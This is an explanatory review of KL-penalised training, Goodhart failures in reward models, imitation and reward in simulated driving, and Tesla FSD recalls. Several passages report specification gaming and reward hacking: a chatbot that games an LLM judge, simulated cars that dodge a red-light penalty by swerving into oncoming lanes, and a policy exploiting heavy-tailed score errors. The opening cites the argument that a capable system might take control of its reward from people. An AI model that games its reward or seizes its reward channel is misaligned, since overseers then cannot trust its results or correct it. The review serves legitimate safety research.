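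The theorem matters only if getting nearly the maximum reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, since the surest way for a capable system to keep its reward high may be to take control of the reward from people. The idealised imitator is also impossible to run, and real networks can have the reverse problem. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* found that a common type of imitator became more certain far from its data, so the KL penalty pulled the learner towards poor guesses about what the expert would do. An imitator whose uncertainty grew away from the data fixed this and gave much better results, but the AI in Theorem 1 exploits that same growing uncertainty.

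The silent-teacher experiment comes closest to a practical test. The base model was Mixtral, a language model that only predicts text. A limit of 10 nats permits behaviour that the base model gives about a 1 in 22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the trained system was within 10 nats of the model of people but more than 10 nats from the people themselves.

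Teaching also got worse. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts and rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat system's about 85 percent of the time and better than the 20-nat system's 89 percent of the time. The experiment supports the claim that a system under a KL limit can switch to simple, inhuman behaviour with little KL divergence. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, as the theorem requires, because silence is simple whether or not it earns reward, and its high reward here came from a quirk of the scoring.

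To address this, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that asks for help. They admit that any KL limit that prevents radically inhuman behaviour could also restrict superhuman ability, so they offer only "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe. A safer action that no person would think of is inhuman in the same sense as a dangerous one, so the limit treats both the same way.

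### Scores that are wildly wrong on rare actions

A KL limit can fail even when the base policy is exactly right. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no divergence from the base policy, but no more true value than the base policy.

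Suppose the error is larger than t with probability 1/t². Errors above a thousand then occur once in a million actions. If the AI makes them happen once in a thousand actions, its average score rises by about 2 points, and it uses about 0.006 nats of its KL budget. It could gain the same 2 points by raising the probability of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million, which would use only about 0.00001 nats. The AI therefore uses less of its KL budget for the same gain when it can find more extreme errors.

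If the harm people do is heavy-tailed, a policy can also stay within a tiny KL limit while its average harm is enormous. A quantilizer prevents this because its cap applies to each action separately, which keeps average harm below k/q. But its benefits can still vanish. Kwa and colleagues show that when an AI picks at random from actions above a score threshold, as a quantilizer does, heavy-tailed errors in the score make the true value of its actions fall back to the human average as the threshold rises.

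If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, the learned scoring functions that developers use to train chatbots. The scores of ordinary chatbot text looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of it 1 percent of the time would raise its KL divergence by over 13 nats and its score by less than 0.03 points. These results are somewhat reassuring about those models, but Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent of true value, and future reward models may behave differently.

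Optimising a bad score can also be harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimisation goes from useless to harmful as errors become heavier-tailed.

The outcome doesn't depend on the tails alone. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one of its cases, the goal falls faster when the heavy-tailed error has a somewhat lighter tail. A designer would therefore need to know both how large the errors get and how they relate to what people want.

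Kwa and colleagues note that a score with a maximum prevents the failure they describe, because no error can then raise the score enormously. The maximum limits what the AI can gain from an error but not the harm the error can do, so a self-driving car scored from 0 to 10 can still kill someone.

### Other ways to measure distance

Cohen and colleagues considered replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, and found it much worse. Moving 5 percentage points of probability onto an action counts the same whether people take that action often or never. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the base policy perfectly copies a trusted person.

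Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend comparing a system with its base policy by the situations it gets into and its actions there, not just by the actions it chooses in each situation. In their simulation of diabetes care, a system that gives slightly less insulin each time looks close to the base policy by its actions alone, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

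Their other change is to replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which is the average of P(a)/Q(a) under P, minus one. It penalises actions that are very rare under the base policy far more heavily. With both changes they can prove a guarantee. If the score and true value have a correlation of r under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence and each gain is in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8 and the score rises by 0.9. If the divergence is 1, true value must rise by at least 0.375. If the divergence is 4, true value could fall by as much as 0.375.

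Laidlaw and colleagues tested these measures in simulations where they knew the true value. In the traffic simulation, the base policy was a standard model of human driving and the score was average speed. A system trained on the score alone learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. The results below are medians of five runs, and higher is better:

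| Simulation | Base policy | Score alone | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

(For the chatbot, comparing situations and comparing actions are equivalent.) Every constraint prevented the disaster in the "score alone" column. But in two of the simulations, KL on actions gave almost no improvement over the base policy, while the new measure did improve on it. The comparison makes all the constraints look somewhat better than they would in practice, because each used the penalty strength that gave the best true value, which a designer normally can't observe.

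Chi-squared divergence protects against strange actions more strongly than KL does, but it also makes habitual errors even harder to correct when the better action is one people rarely take. In the earlier example, never running the red light gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.02, about the same as under KL. Raising the probability of a full stop from 0.001 to 0.99 gives about 980, compared with 6.8 nats under KL.

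Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest comparing only the situations a system reaches, not its actions. This may be more helpful here because it allows unusual actions that lead to familiar situations. It gave the best results in the pandemic simulation, where it worked better with KL divergence than with chi-squared.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also favours chi-squared divergence, for a statistical reason. When human feedback covers few of the responses a model could give, KL divergence doesn't do enough to keep the model away from responses whose quality nobody has checked.

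### Repairing the score

More recent work has put more effort into correcting the score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give cautious estimates. A chatbot did much better with a KL penalty than without one when the reward model was ordinary, but it did better without the penalty when the reward model was cautious. The penalty had been excluding the best policies, which were far from the starting model.

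A penalty may also do little when the training score is flawed enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a chatbot on scores from another language model and tried KL penalties of four strengths. The chatbot showed similar specification gaming at all four strengths when evaluated by a stronger judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some developers, including the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, have stopped using the penalty.

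*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) explains why a KL penalty preserves the original model's mistakes when they score as well as correct answers. Under the best policy for that penalty, two answers with the same score keep the relative odds they had in the original model. If an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers as well as right ones, training makes accepted answers more common, but the share of them that are wrong stays the same for each question.

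Actual training can depart from this in either direction. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems without relying on a KL penalty, using a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each problem. At first, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, training cut this share to 2.5 percent, because training on the other problems taught the network to avoid each problem's wrong answer. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16 percent, and with a larger training step it rose by 60 percentage points. Two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies that differed by as much as 38 points. The errors to fix first are the ones the model repeats across different problems.

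*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for such errors during training. A language model periodically reviews the output of the model being trained, identifies flaws that the score seems to encourage and writes penalties for them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the original score alone eventually worsened results on outside tests even as the score kept rising. Adding the penalties allowed training to continue for longer and improved the final results.

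It also matters which actions people check. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers a model whose typical outputs are fine but whose rare bad outputs score too highly. Experts who check typical outputs will hardly ever see the bad ones. Suppose there are 100 kinds of bad output, with a combined probability of one in a thousand. By the paper's formulas, about 71,000 checks of typical outputs would probably still leave enough errors in the score for training to exploit. About 1,500 checks would be enough if the experts checked outputs that optimisation is likely to favour.

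In an experiment on writing clinical notes, correcting the score with checks of typical outputs left the gaming in place, while checks chosen by the new method reduced it. Similarly, when estimating k for a quantilizer, watching what people usually do is an inefficient way to find harm in the high-scoring actions that the AI will choose more often. Dandapanthula and colleagues' method assumes that the original score is already fairly close to the truth, which they acknowledge designers usually can't verify.

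## Driving policies trained to imitate people

Researchers can let a simulated car crash thousands of times and count what went wrong. Several groups have compared cars trained to imitate people, cars trained only to maximize a score, and cars trained to do both. Their results suggest that imitation can pass on human mistakes, and that it has other dangers even when the people in the data drive perfectly.

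### Three sources of danger

An imitator can be dangerous because it faithfully copies people's mistakes, as at the stop sign. A more accurate imitator wouldn't fix this.

An imitator can also be dangerous because small copying errors compound. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up closer to the edge of the road than drivers in the recordings usually were. The imitator then has fewer examples to go on, so its next choice is likely to be worse. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes how this can end with the car off the road. In *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that had learned by plain copying drifted out of its lane after a few seconds.

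Even a low error rate can start this process. An imitator that makes ten choices a second and gets one in a thousand wrong has about a 9 percent chance of at least one error in nine seconds. A better imitator would fix most of this because it would have fewer errors to recover from.

The remaining danger is the *imitation gap*, which arises when the driver and the car perceive different things. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings of driving in clear weather and then has to drive in fog. It should slow down, but the drivers in the recordings didn't, because they could see far ahead. Imitating them more accurately would only keep the car closer to the clear-weather speed. Ordinary recordings have a milder version of this problem. A driver may react to a horn that the car has no microphone to hear, or miss something in a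 blind spot that the car's sensors detect.

Grislain and colleagues first showed the problem in a maze. The expert always knew where the goal was and went straight to it, while the imitator could see the goal only from close by. The imitator needed to explore, but it never learned to because the expert never did. When expert and imitator had the same view, even a limited one, copying worked perfectly. When their views differ, the imitator has to learn to explore from something other than the recordings, such as a reward.

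They then restricted what simulated cars could see, using traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second recordings from six US cities. For each of six kinds of vision, they compared training cars only to copy human drivers with training that added a small penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. When cars could see only within a four-metre circle, they left the road in 7.2 percent of scenes without the penalty and 4.3 percent with it.

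These results are weaker evidence for an imitation gap than those from the maze. Shrinking the imitator's view to four metres raised its collision rate only from 22.2 to 24.3 percent, so most of its collisions probably had another cause. The penalty also helped cars with the full view. Grislain and colleagues point out that even the full view leaves out things a driver perceives, such as traffic sounds, but compounding errors could also explain these results.

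The most convincing case is the car with the narrowest view, a four-metre cone in front of it. The penalty made this car drive less like the recorded person, and the share of time it spent in collision fell from 5.7 to 3.7 percent. Cars trained with the penalty also braked hard when something came into view, whereas human drivers had seen it earlier and slowed smoothly.

### Adding a reward for safety

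Researchers had been combining imitation with rewards for some time. Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety*, compared several methods on recordings from one roundabout. Each car followed a fixed path and chose only its speed. The researchers measured each car's distance from the human driver's recorded position, how often it collided, and how often it hit something in a 60-degree cone in front of it, since the car was more likely to be responsible for those crashes.

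They tested plain copying and a method called GAIL, in which the imitator practises in simulation. A second network learns to tell the imitator's driving from a person's, and the imitator gets a reward when that network can't. They also tested a method that used only a reward for moving forward without colliding, and one that combined both kinds of reward. The 128 test scenes lasted 15 seconds each. In the first three columns below, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and in the last column they follow rules that let them react.

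| Training method | Distance from the person (15 s) | Collisions | Front collisions | Collisions in reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 13.2 m | 86% | 64% | 82% |
| GAIL | 4.7 m | 40% | 30% | 78% |
| Reward only | 8.1 m | 17% | 10% | 40% |
| Reward only, practice in both kinds of traffic | 6.4 m | 17% | 10% | 21% |
| Combined, practice in both kinds of traffic | 4.7 m | 10% | 8% | 32% |

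Plain copying was both the least human-like and the most dangerous method, which Koeberle and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. The trade-off in their title appears between GAIL, which stayed closer to human driving, and training on the reward, which prevented more collisions. The combined method seems to avoid this trade-off only when the other vehicles replay recorded movements. When the other vehicles reacted to it, it crashed more often than the reward-only car trained in the same two kinds of traffic.

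Later that year, researchers at the driverless-car company Waymo tried a similar combination on a much larger scale. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), they used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco and a simple reward for keeping away from other vehicles and the edge of the road, leaving everything else to imitation. To find difficult scenes, they trained a classifier to predict where an existing planner would have a collision or near miss.

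In the hardest 1 percent of scenes, the system that combined imitation with a reward crashed or left the road 2.6 percent of the time. The best system trained only to imitate failed 4.2 percent of the time, so adding the reward cut failures by 38 percent. A system trained on the reward alone failed 4.3 percent of the time. Across ordinary scenes, the combined system failed 2.8 percent of the time and the best imitator 2.5 percent, a difference within the variation between training runs. The reward therefore helped most in situations that human drivers seldom get into.

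Some of the improvement may have come from driving more slowly. The combined system covered 88 percent of the distance the human drivers did, compared with 97 percent for the best imitator. Adding a small reward for progress recovered some of that distance with little loss of safety.

The Waymo researchers also sorted a sample of failures by cause. The combined system clipped other objects and left the road less often than the imitator. But it had seven crashes after straying into another lane or merging badly, while the imitator had none. The reward didn't cover traffic rules, so only its imitation training taught the system to stay in the correct lane.

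### Paths that look human but are unsafe

A single copying error can be dangerous even if it doesn't compound. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DriveDPO* that imitation training usually measures the size of an error but not its direction. If a person brakes hard and stops just behind another car, an imitator that stops a metre too early is probably safe, while one that stops a metre too late may hit the car. The usual training penalty is the same for both. Similarly, when a person overtakes with little room to spare, an almost identical path that differs by a few centimetres can end in a collision.

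The system chooses from a fixed set of paths that summarise recorded human driving, so every option resembles something people do. In the first of two training steps, each path gets a target probability based on how close it is to the human driver's path and on a safety score from a simulator. The formula raises each of these to a power and multiplies the results, so a path with a safety score near zero gets almost no probability, however human it looks.

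In the second step, the system learns from pairs of paths, one good and one unsafe. Shang and colleagues pick an unsafe path that is very close to the human path or the good one, which teaches the system to detect small differences that matter for safety.

On the NAVSIM benchmark, the system scored 90.0 out of 100, 1.9 points better than the best imitation-based method. The recorded human driving scored 94.8, losing points almost entirely for slow progress, and had no at-fault collisions. Several imitation methods scored about 98 out of 100 for avoiding such collisions, so they crashed in some scenes where the people they copied did not. Mistakes copied from people can't explain those crashes, because a safe, human-typical path existed in each scene and the imitators failed to choose it.

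### Learning without human driving

A designer can also train a policy without any human driving. GIGAFLOW (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) learned by *self-play*, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles and the policy improves by driving among them. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that GIGAFLOW averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in a long self-play test. The policy also scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three benchmarks in the CARLA simulator.

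GIGAFLOW took a lot of reward design. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count nine individually tuned terms in its reward. Sisask and colleagues built a similar system, using a map of Tartu in Estonia, and list the terms they took from GIGAFLOW. The car earns reward for reaching points along its route, staying near the centre of its lane, facing along the road and keeping moving. It loses reward for collisions, hitting the edge of the road, crossing a red light, and harsh acceleration or braking. Most of the weights vary at random from car to car, so some cars put avoiding collisions above everything else and others nearly ignore them.

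The Tartu cars scored only 17 to 30 on the same benchmarks, and some of their failures came directly from the reward. It had no penalty for crossing a stop line, because most stop lines in Tartu only require drivers to give way. In CARLA, the cars drove through stop signs. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 of these violations and found that in 62 percent the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24 percent it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. The remaining 14 percent were dangerous. These cars had never seen a person drive, but they still developed rolling stops when nothing rewarded a full stop.

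The cars also avoided the penalty for running red lights by swerving into the oncoming lane, because the simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the junction. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. (Most of the others occurred because the two simulators differed in when they counted a car as having crossed.) Few drivers would swerve like this, so a human-likeness constraint could plausibly prevent this kind of specification gaming.

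Sisask and colleagues believe that GIGAFLOW's reward for traffic lights was very similar to theirs, yet GIGAFLOW hardly ever ran red lights. Sisask and colleagues used networks about ten times smaller and trained on a different map, but they don't know which difference mattered. A designed reward can evidently work well without human data, though it is hard to tell in advance whether a particular one will.

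### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried to replace most of this reward design with a little human data. Their cars gained one point for reaching a destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. They warn that a car trained on that reward alone might learn to arrive in reverse or sideways.

In the first of two training steps, the researchers fitted a small imitator, called the *anchor*, to between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving from the Waymo dataset. They used only the movements of the car that made each recording, because these data were the cleanest and an expert was driving.

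They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy from scratch by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. They penalized the new policy by 0.075 times KL(anchor‖AI) in every situation it reached. This direction of KL, with people first, penalizes a policy relatively little for making rare actions common.

Cornelisse and colleagues ran their main test on 10,000 scenes held out of training. The policy controlled one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. Recorded traffic can't react to the car, so it sometimes hits it from behind. A collision therefore counts as *at fault* only if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it. For comparison, they also tested SMART, a leading imitation model that had been trained on the full dataset and then trained further in simulation.

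| Training method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

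Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds compared with self-play alone, and by more than half compared with imitation on 2,500 times as much data. With more than 30 minutes of data, the differences in at-fault collisions are within the margins of error.

However, the anchored cars left the road about twice as often as the unanchored ones, so the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road hardly changed. It was 96.7 percent without an anchor, 96.8 percent with the 30-minute anchor and 97.3 percent with the three-hour one.

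The anchor seems to have made more difference to how bad the crashes were. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by the change in a car's speed on impact, which is closely related to the risk of injury. With the anchor, the largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second, and the mean fell from 2.10 to 1.78. The speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour in only 2.0 percent of the anchored cars' at-fault crashes, compared with 23.3 percent of the unanchored cars'. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the figures for the unanchored cars are inconsistent. If 23.3 percent of their crashes were above 15 miles per hour and 61.6 percent were above 5, the mean would have to be more than 2.4 metres per second, not 2.10.

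Much of the improvement may come from slowing down. An agent that values future reward less than immediate reward does best by arriving as soon as possible, and people don't drive that way. Unanchored cars finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, while anchored cars took 6.4. The anchored cars also kept longer gaps, cut in less and gave way at junctions. A well-chosen speed penalty might have produced some of this without human data. The unanchored cars were trained by self-play with a deliberately crude reward, so the comparison doesn't show that an anchor is safer than a reward as elaborate as GIGAFLOW's.

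### How weak the anchor was

When the 30-minute anchor controlled the car by itself, it reached the destination safely in only 37 percent of scenes, while the policy trained with it succeeded in 97 percent. Even the 30-hour anchor managed only 67 percent. The penalty was therefore too light to make the new policy copy the anchor's failures, at least those that lowered the reward. But it still strongly affected choices that the reward did not determine, such as speed. The average distance between the car and the recorded driver along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres.

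The policy used more human information than the 30 minutes of driving data. Self-play took its road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which reflect where people were and where they went. With the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate was 14 percent when the policy trained on ten scenes and 0.7 percent when it trained on 50,000. This information is much cheaper to collect than good recordings of driving, but a designer with only half an hour of human data couldn't expect these results.

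Policies that resembled people more closely weren't always safer. Cornelisse and colleagues also scored realism with a standard Waymo benchmark, which compares features of a policy's driving, such as speed, acceleration and distance from other vehicles, with those in the recordings. Self-play alone scored 0.680, self-play with the 30-minute anchor scored 0.725, and SMART scored 0.755. SMART was the most realistic but had more than twice the at-fault collision rate of self-play with the anchor.

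The benchmark may be part of the reason. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene in which the recorded car turned into a car park while the simulated car carried on along the road. The benchmark marked the simulated car down although it had done nothing wrong. When sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to collide or leave the road, the benchmark also gives a higher score to simulated cars that do the same.

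SPACeR also anchors self-play to human data, but much more strongly. Chang and colleagues used a large imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset. The model received the whole scene as input, while each simulated car received only its surroundings. They applied the penalty in the other direction, KL(AI‖human), and could also reward a car directly for actions to which the model gave high probability. Realism rose from 0.710 with self-play alone to 0.741. The imitation model reached 0.766, but the SPACeR cars collided and left the road less often.

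Chang and colleagues found that the quality of the anchor mattered surprisingly little. When they replaced it with a model a tenth of the size, whose own realism was only 0.636, the resulting policy still scored 0.732. They describe the anchor as a "soft prior" rather than a target for direct imitation. But when they tried the method Cornelisse and Vinitsky used in 2024, with an anchor that saw only one car's surroundings, realism rose only to 0.716, so a rough anchor apparently isn't always enough.

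The direct reward for human-likeness was much less useful than the KL penalty. Used alone, it made the cars' behaviour less varied, because it favoured the single most likely action in situations where different people act differently. When Chang and colleagues kept the KL penalty but removed the reward for reaching a destination, realism improved slightly.

These results don't settle which direction of KL divergence is better for driving. SPACeR had a stronger anchor than Cornelisse and colleagues' system but trained for a twentieth as many steps. Cornelisse and colleagues also point out that pedestrians and cyclists in SPACeR's main training runs followed their recorded movements. The cars could therefore learn about human behaviour from these people as well as from the anchor.

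Some researchers prefer to train without an anchor. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that the 2024 method ties cars to recorded behaviour when self-play could explore beyond it. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without any human driving data. The 2026 anchor experiments partly answer *TerraZero*'s objection by showing that a policy can become far better than its anchor, but they show this only for mistakes that the reward punishes. If an anchor had learned to make rolling stops at empty junctions, it would encourage the car to do the same, and neither the reward nor the collision and off-road measures in Cornelisse and colleagues' experiments would register the mistake.

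### What simulation leaves out

Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't know how far their results apply to real roads. One reason is that their cars received exact positions and sizes for nearby vehicles. A real car has to estimate these from its sensors, and errors in the estimates could create the imitation gap that Grislain and colleagues describe.

Recorded traffic is also a poor stand-in for people, because it never brakes or swerves in response to the car being tested. Chang and colleagues rated 38 driving planners and found that the ratings changed when reactive simulated drivers replaced the recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues found that a policy could specialise in recorded traffic. When they trained cars against the recordings, without self-play, at-fault collisions in the recorded scenes fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent, which is better than any of the anchored self-play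 results. But the same cars did worse than the anchored ones when copies of themselves controlled the other vehicles.

The methods differed less in harder scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 test scenes in which the car's path crossed other road users' paths most often, and ran each policy ten times in each scene. At-fault collisions rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent for policies trained with at least 30 minutes of human data and the full set of training scenes. SMART's rate was 2.7 percent, so these policies had almost lost their clear advantage over imitation. Self-play without an anchor was still worse, at 4.9 percent. Some of the crashes were nearly impossible to avoid because a recorded vehicle cut in abruptly. Cornelisse and colleagues also suspect that training included too few difficult encounters.

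The researchers also say they don't know exactly how self-play corrects the anchor's mistakes or how bad an anchor can be before the method fails. The anchor learned from recordings of expert drivers, so the experiments don't test one that learned from ordinary motorists.

All of these cars also crash far too often for real roads. The 10,000 test scenes come from about 25 hours of recorded driving, so an at-fault collision rate of 0.6 percent means about 60 crashes, or more than two per hour of recording. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' movements in a sample of about 10,000 scenes, there were no collisions. The simulations can show which training methods remove common failures, but a car fit for the road has to avoid failures so rare that 25 hours of driving would probably contain none.

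## Human-like driving on public roads

Automated cars on public roads meet situations that simulations leave out, and some of their unsafe behaviour has led to recalls and investigations. When one of these cars does something that careless drivers also do, engineers may have programmed the behaviour deliberately, or the software may have learned it from recordings of people driving. The car may also have malfunctioned in a way that happens to look human, for instance by misreading a traffic light.

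The right remedy for unsafe driving depends on its cause. Engineers can delete a rule they wrote, but a habit the car learned from people needs different training, and making the car drive more like people would entrench it. More human-like driving might well prevent a malfunction such as driving on the wrong side of the road, though, because few people do that.

### Habits that Tesla chose

Tesla deliberately let its cars roll through stop signs years before version 12 learned to do so from videos. In October 2020 it gave early testers of Full Self-Driving (FSD) a function called "rolling stop". According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the driver had to turn the function on, and it worked only at junctions where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The car also had to be travelling below 5.6 miles per hour with sufficient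 visibility, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car came to a full stop.

A driver in a hurry is unlikely to be this careful, so the programmed behaviour was probably safer than the human habit. But the car relied on its cameras to detect other cars and people, and it could have rolled towards a pedestrian they had missed.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to disable the function in all 53,822 affected cars. It knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, but this is weak evidence of safety because a single rolling stop rarely hurts anyone. The repair was simple because rolling stops were a separate function that Tesla could turn off. Version 12 had no such function, so Tesla had to train the software to come to a full stop.

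In October 2025 Tesla reintroduced a driving profile called "Mad Max". In the release notes, Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). Within a day, people had posted videos of cars in this mode driving more than 15 mph over the limit and rolling through stop signs. One owner described travelling at 65 mph in a 35 mph zone.

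The higher speed was a design choice, since more assertive profiles also have a higher maximum speed, according to the notes. The rolling stops could have been part of the design too, but the profile could instead have weakened the effect of Tesla's earlier training against them, if they were a habit the system had learned.

NHTSA contacted Tesla for more information about the Mad Max mode. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic laws. Profiles like Mad Max let owners choose which kind of human driver their car resembles. A rule that only required the car to drive within the human range would allow both Mad Max and a cautious profile, because plenty of people drive the way Mad Max does.

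### Faults without a known cause

In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars that had FSD Beta or were about to get it. Fortune (2023) reported that regulators had pressured the company to do so. NHTSA was concerned about four things the cars did:

- They drove through yellow lights that had been on for some time.
- They did not stop properly at some stop signs.
- They did not always adjust their speed correctly where the limit changed.
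- They went straight on from turn-only lanes.

Ordinary drivers do all of these, but that doesn't show that the software learned them from people. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) gives no cause. It mentions that the car's speed could depend on an offset the driver had chosen, so some of the speeding may have been deliberate design. The recall came before version 12, and the older software probably relied more on written rules, so a designed habit or a programming fault is somewhat more likely.

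Tesla and NHTSA described the stop-sign problem differently. Tesla referred to the "perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", which suggests that the car stopped too briefly. NHTSA wrote that the car might enter the junction without coming to a complete stop. If NHTSA was right, some cars were still rolling through stop signs a year after Tesla disabled the function designed to do that. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but issued the recall anyway. The company had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

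In October 2025, NHTSA opened a larger investigation, PE25012, covering about 2.9 million Teslas (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The agency had 58 incident reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles. Other reports described cars crossing double yellow lines or trying to turn onto a road in the wrong direction despite warning signs.

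These incidents look less like inherited habits, because most drivers stop at red lights and keep to their own side of the road. At least some of the cars apparently stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the junction. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there.

It is still conceivable that the software learned this fault from recordings of human driving. Drivers in most of the United States may turn right on red after stopping, so the recordings contain many cars that lawfully pull away from a red light, and a network might apply that behaviour in the wrong place. NHTSA's documents contain no evidence for or against this. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that investigators traced the fault to the software's decisions, not its cameras. But that conclusion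 does not appear in NHTSA's opening document, and some of the complaints in it involve cars that failed to detect or display the correct signal.

By December 2025 NHTSA had about 80 reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla to explain each crash, with a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It wanted to know what the software perceived, whether that was accurate, what the software planned to do, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The answers could show whether the software misperceived the road or made a bad decision. If it correctly registered a red light and planned to drive through it, the fault was in the decision. Finding out whether that decision came from human data would require more work, such as examining the network's training data.

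NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 17 April 2026 to finish answering the question about crashes. On 2 September, Sina reported that the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall.

Even less is known about a fatal crash in New Jersey in July 2025. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) describes how a Model 3 ran a stop sign and hit a car that was turning left, killing its 82-year-old driver. Local reports mentioned no driver-assistance system. Tesla marked such a system as "Verified Engaged" in its report to NHTSA, but redacted other parts of the report. Lambert's headline leaves open whether the car was using Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. The software might have copied a human habit, missed the sign, or not been designed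 to stop there, and the Tesla's driver didn't prevent the crash either.

Tesla's problems in fog and glare are easier to classify as a malfunction, although people also drive too fast in fog. In a separate investigation, NHTSA examined the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is obscured. Sina reports that this software didn't detect poor visibility early enough to give drivers time to react. The investigation covers nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian in November 2023, and NHTSA extended it to about 3.2 million cars in March 2026.

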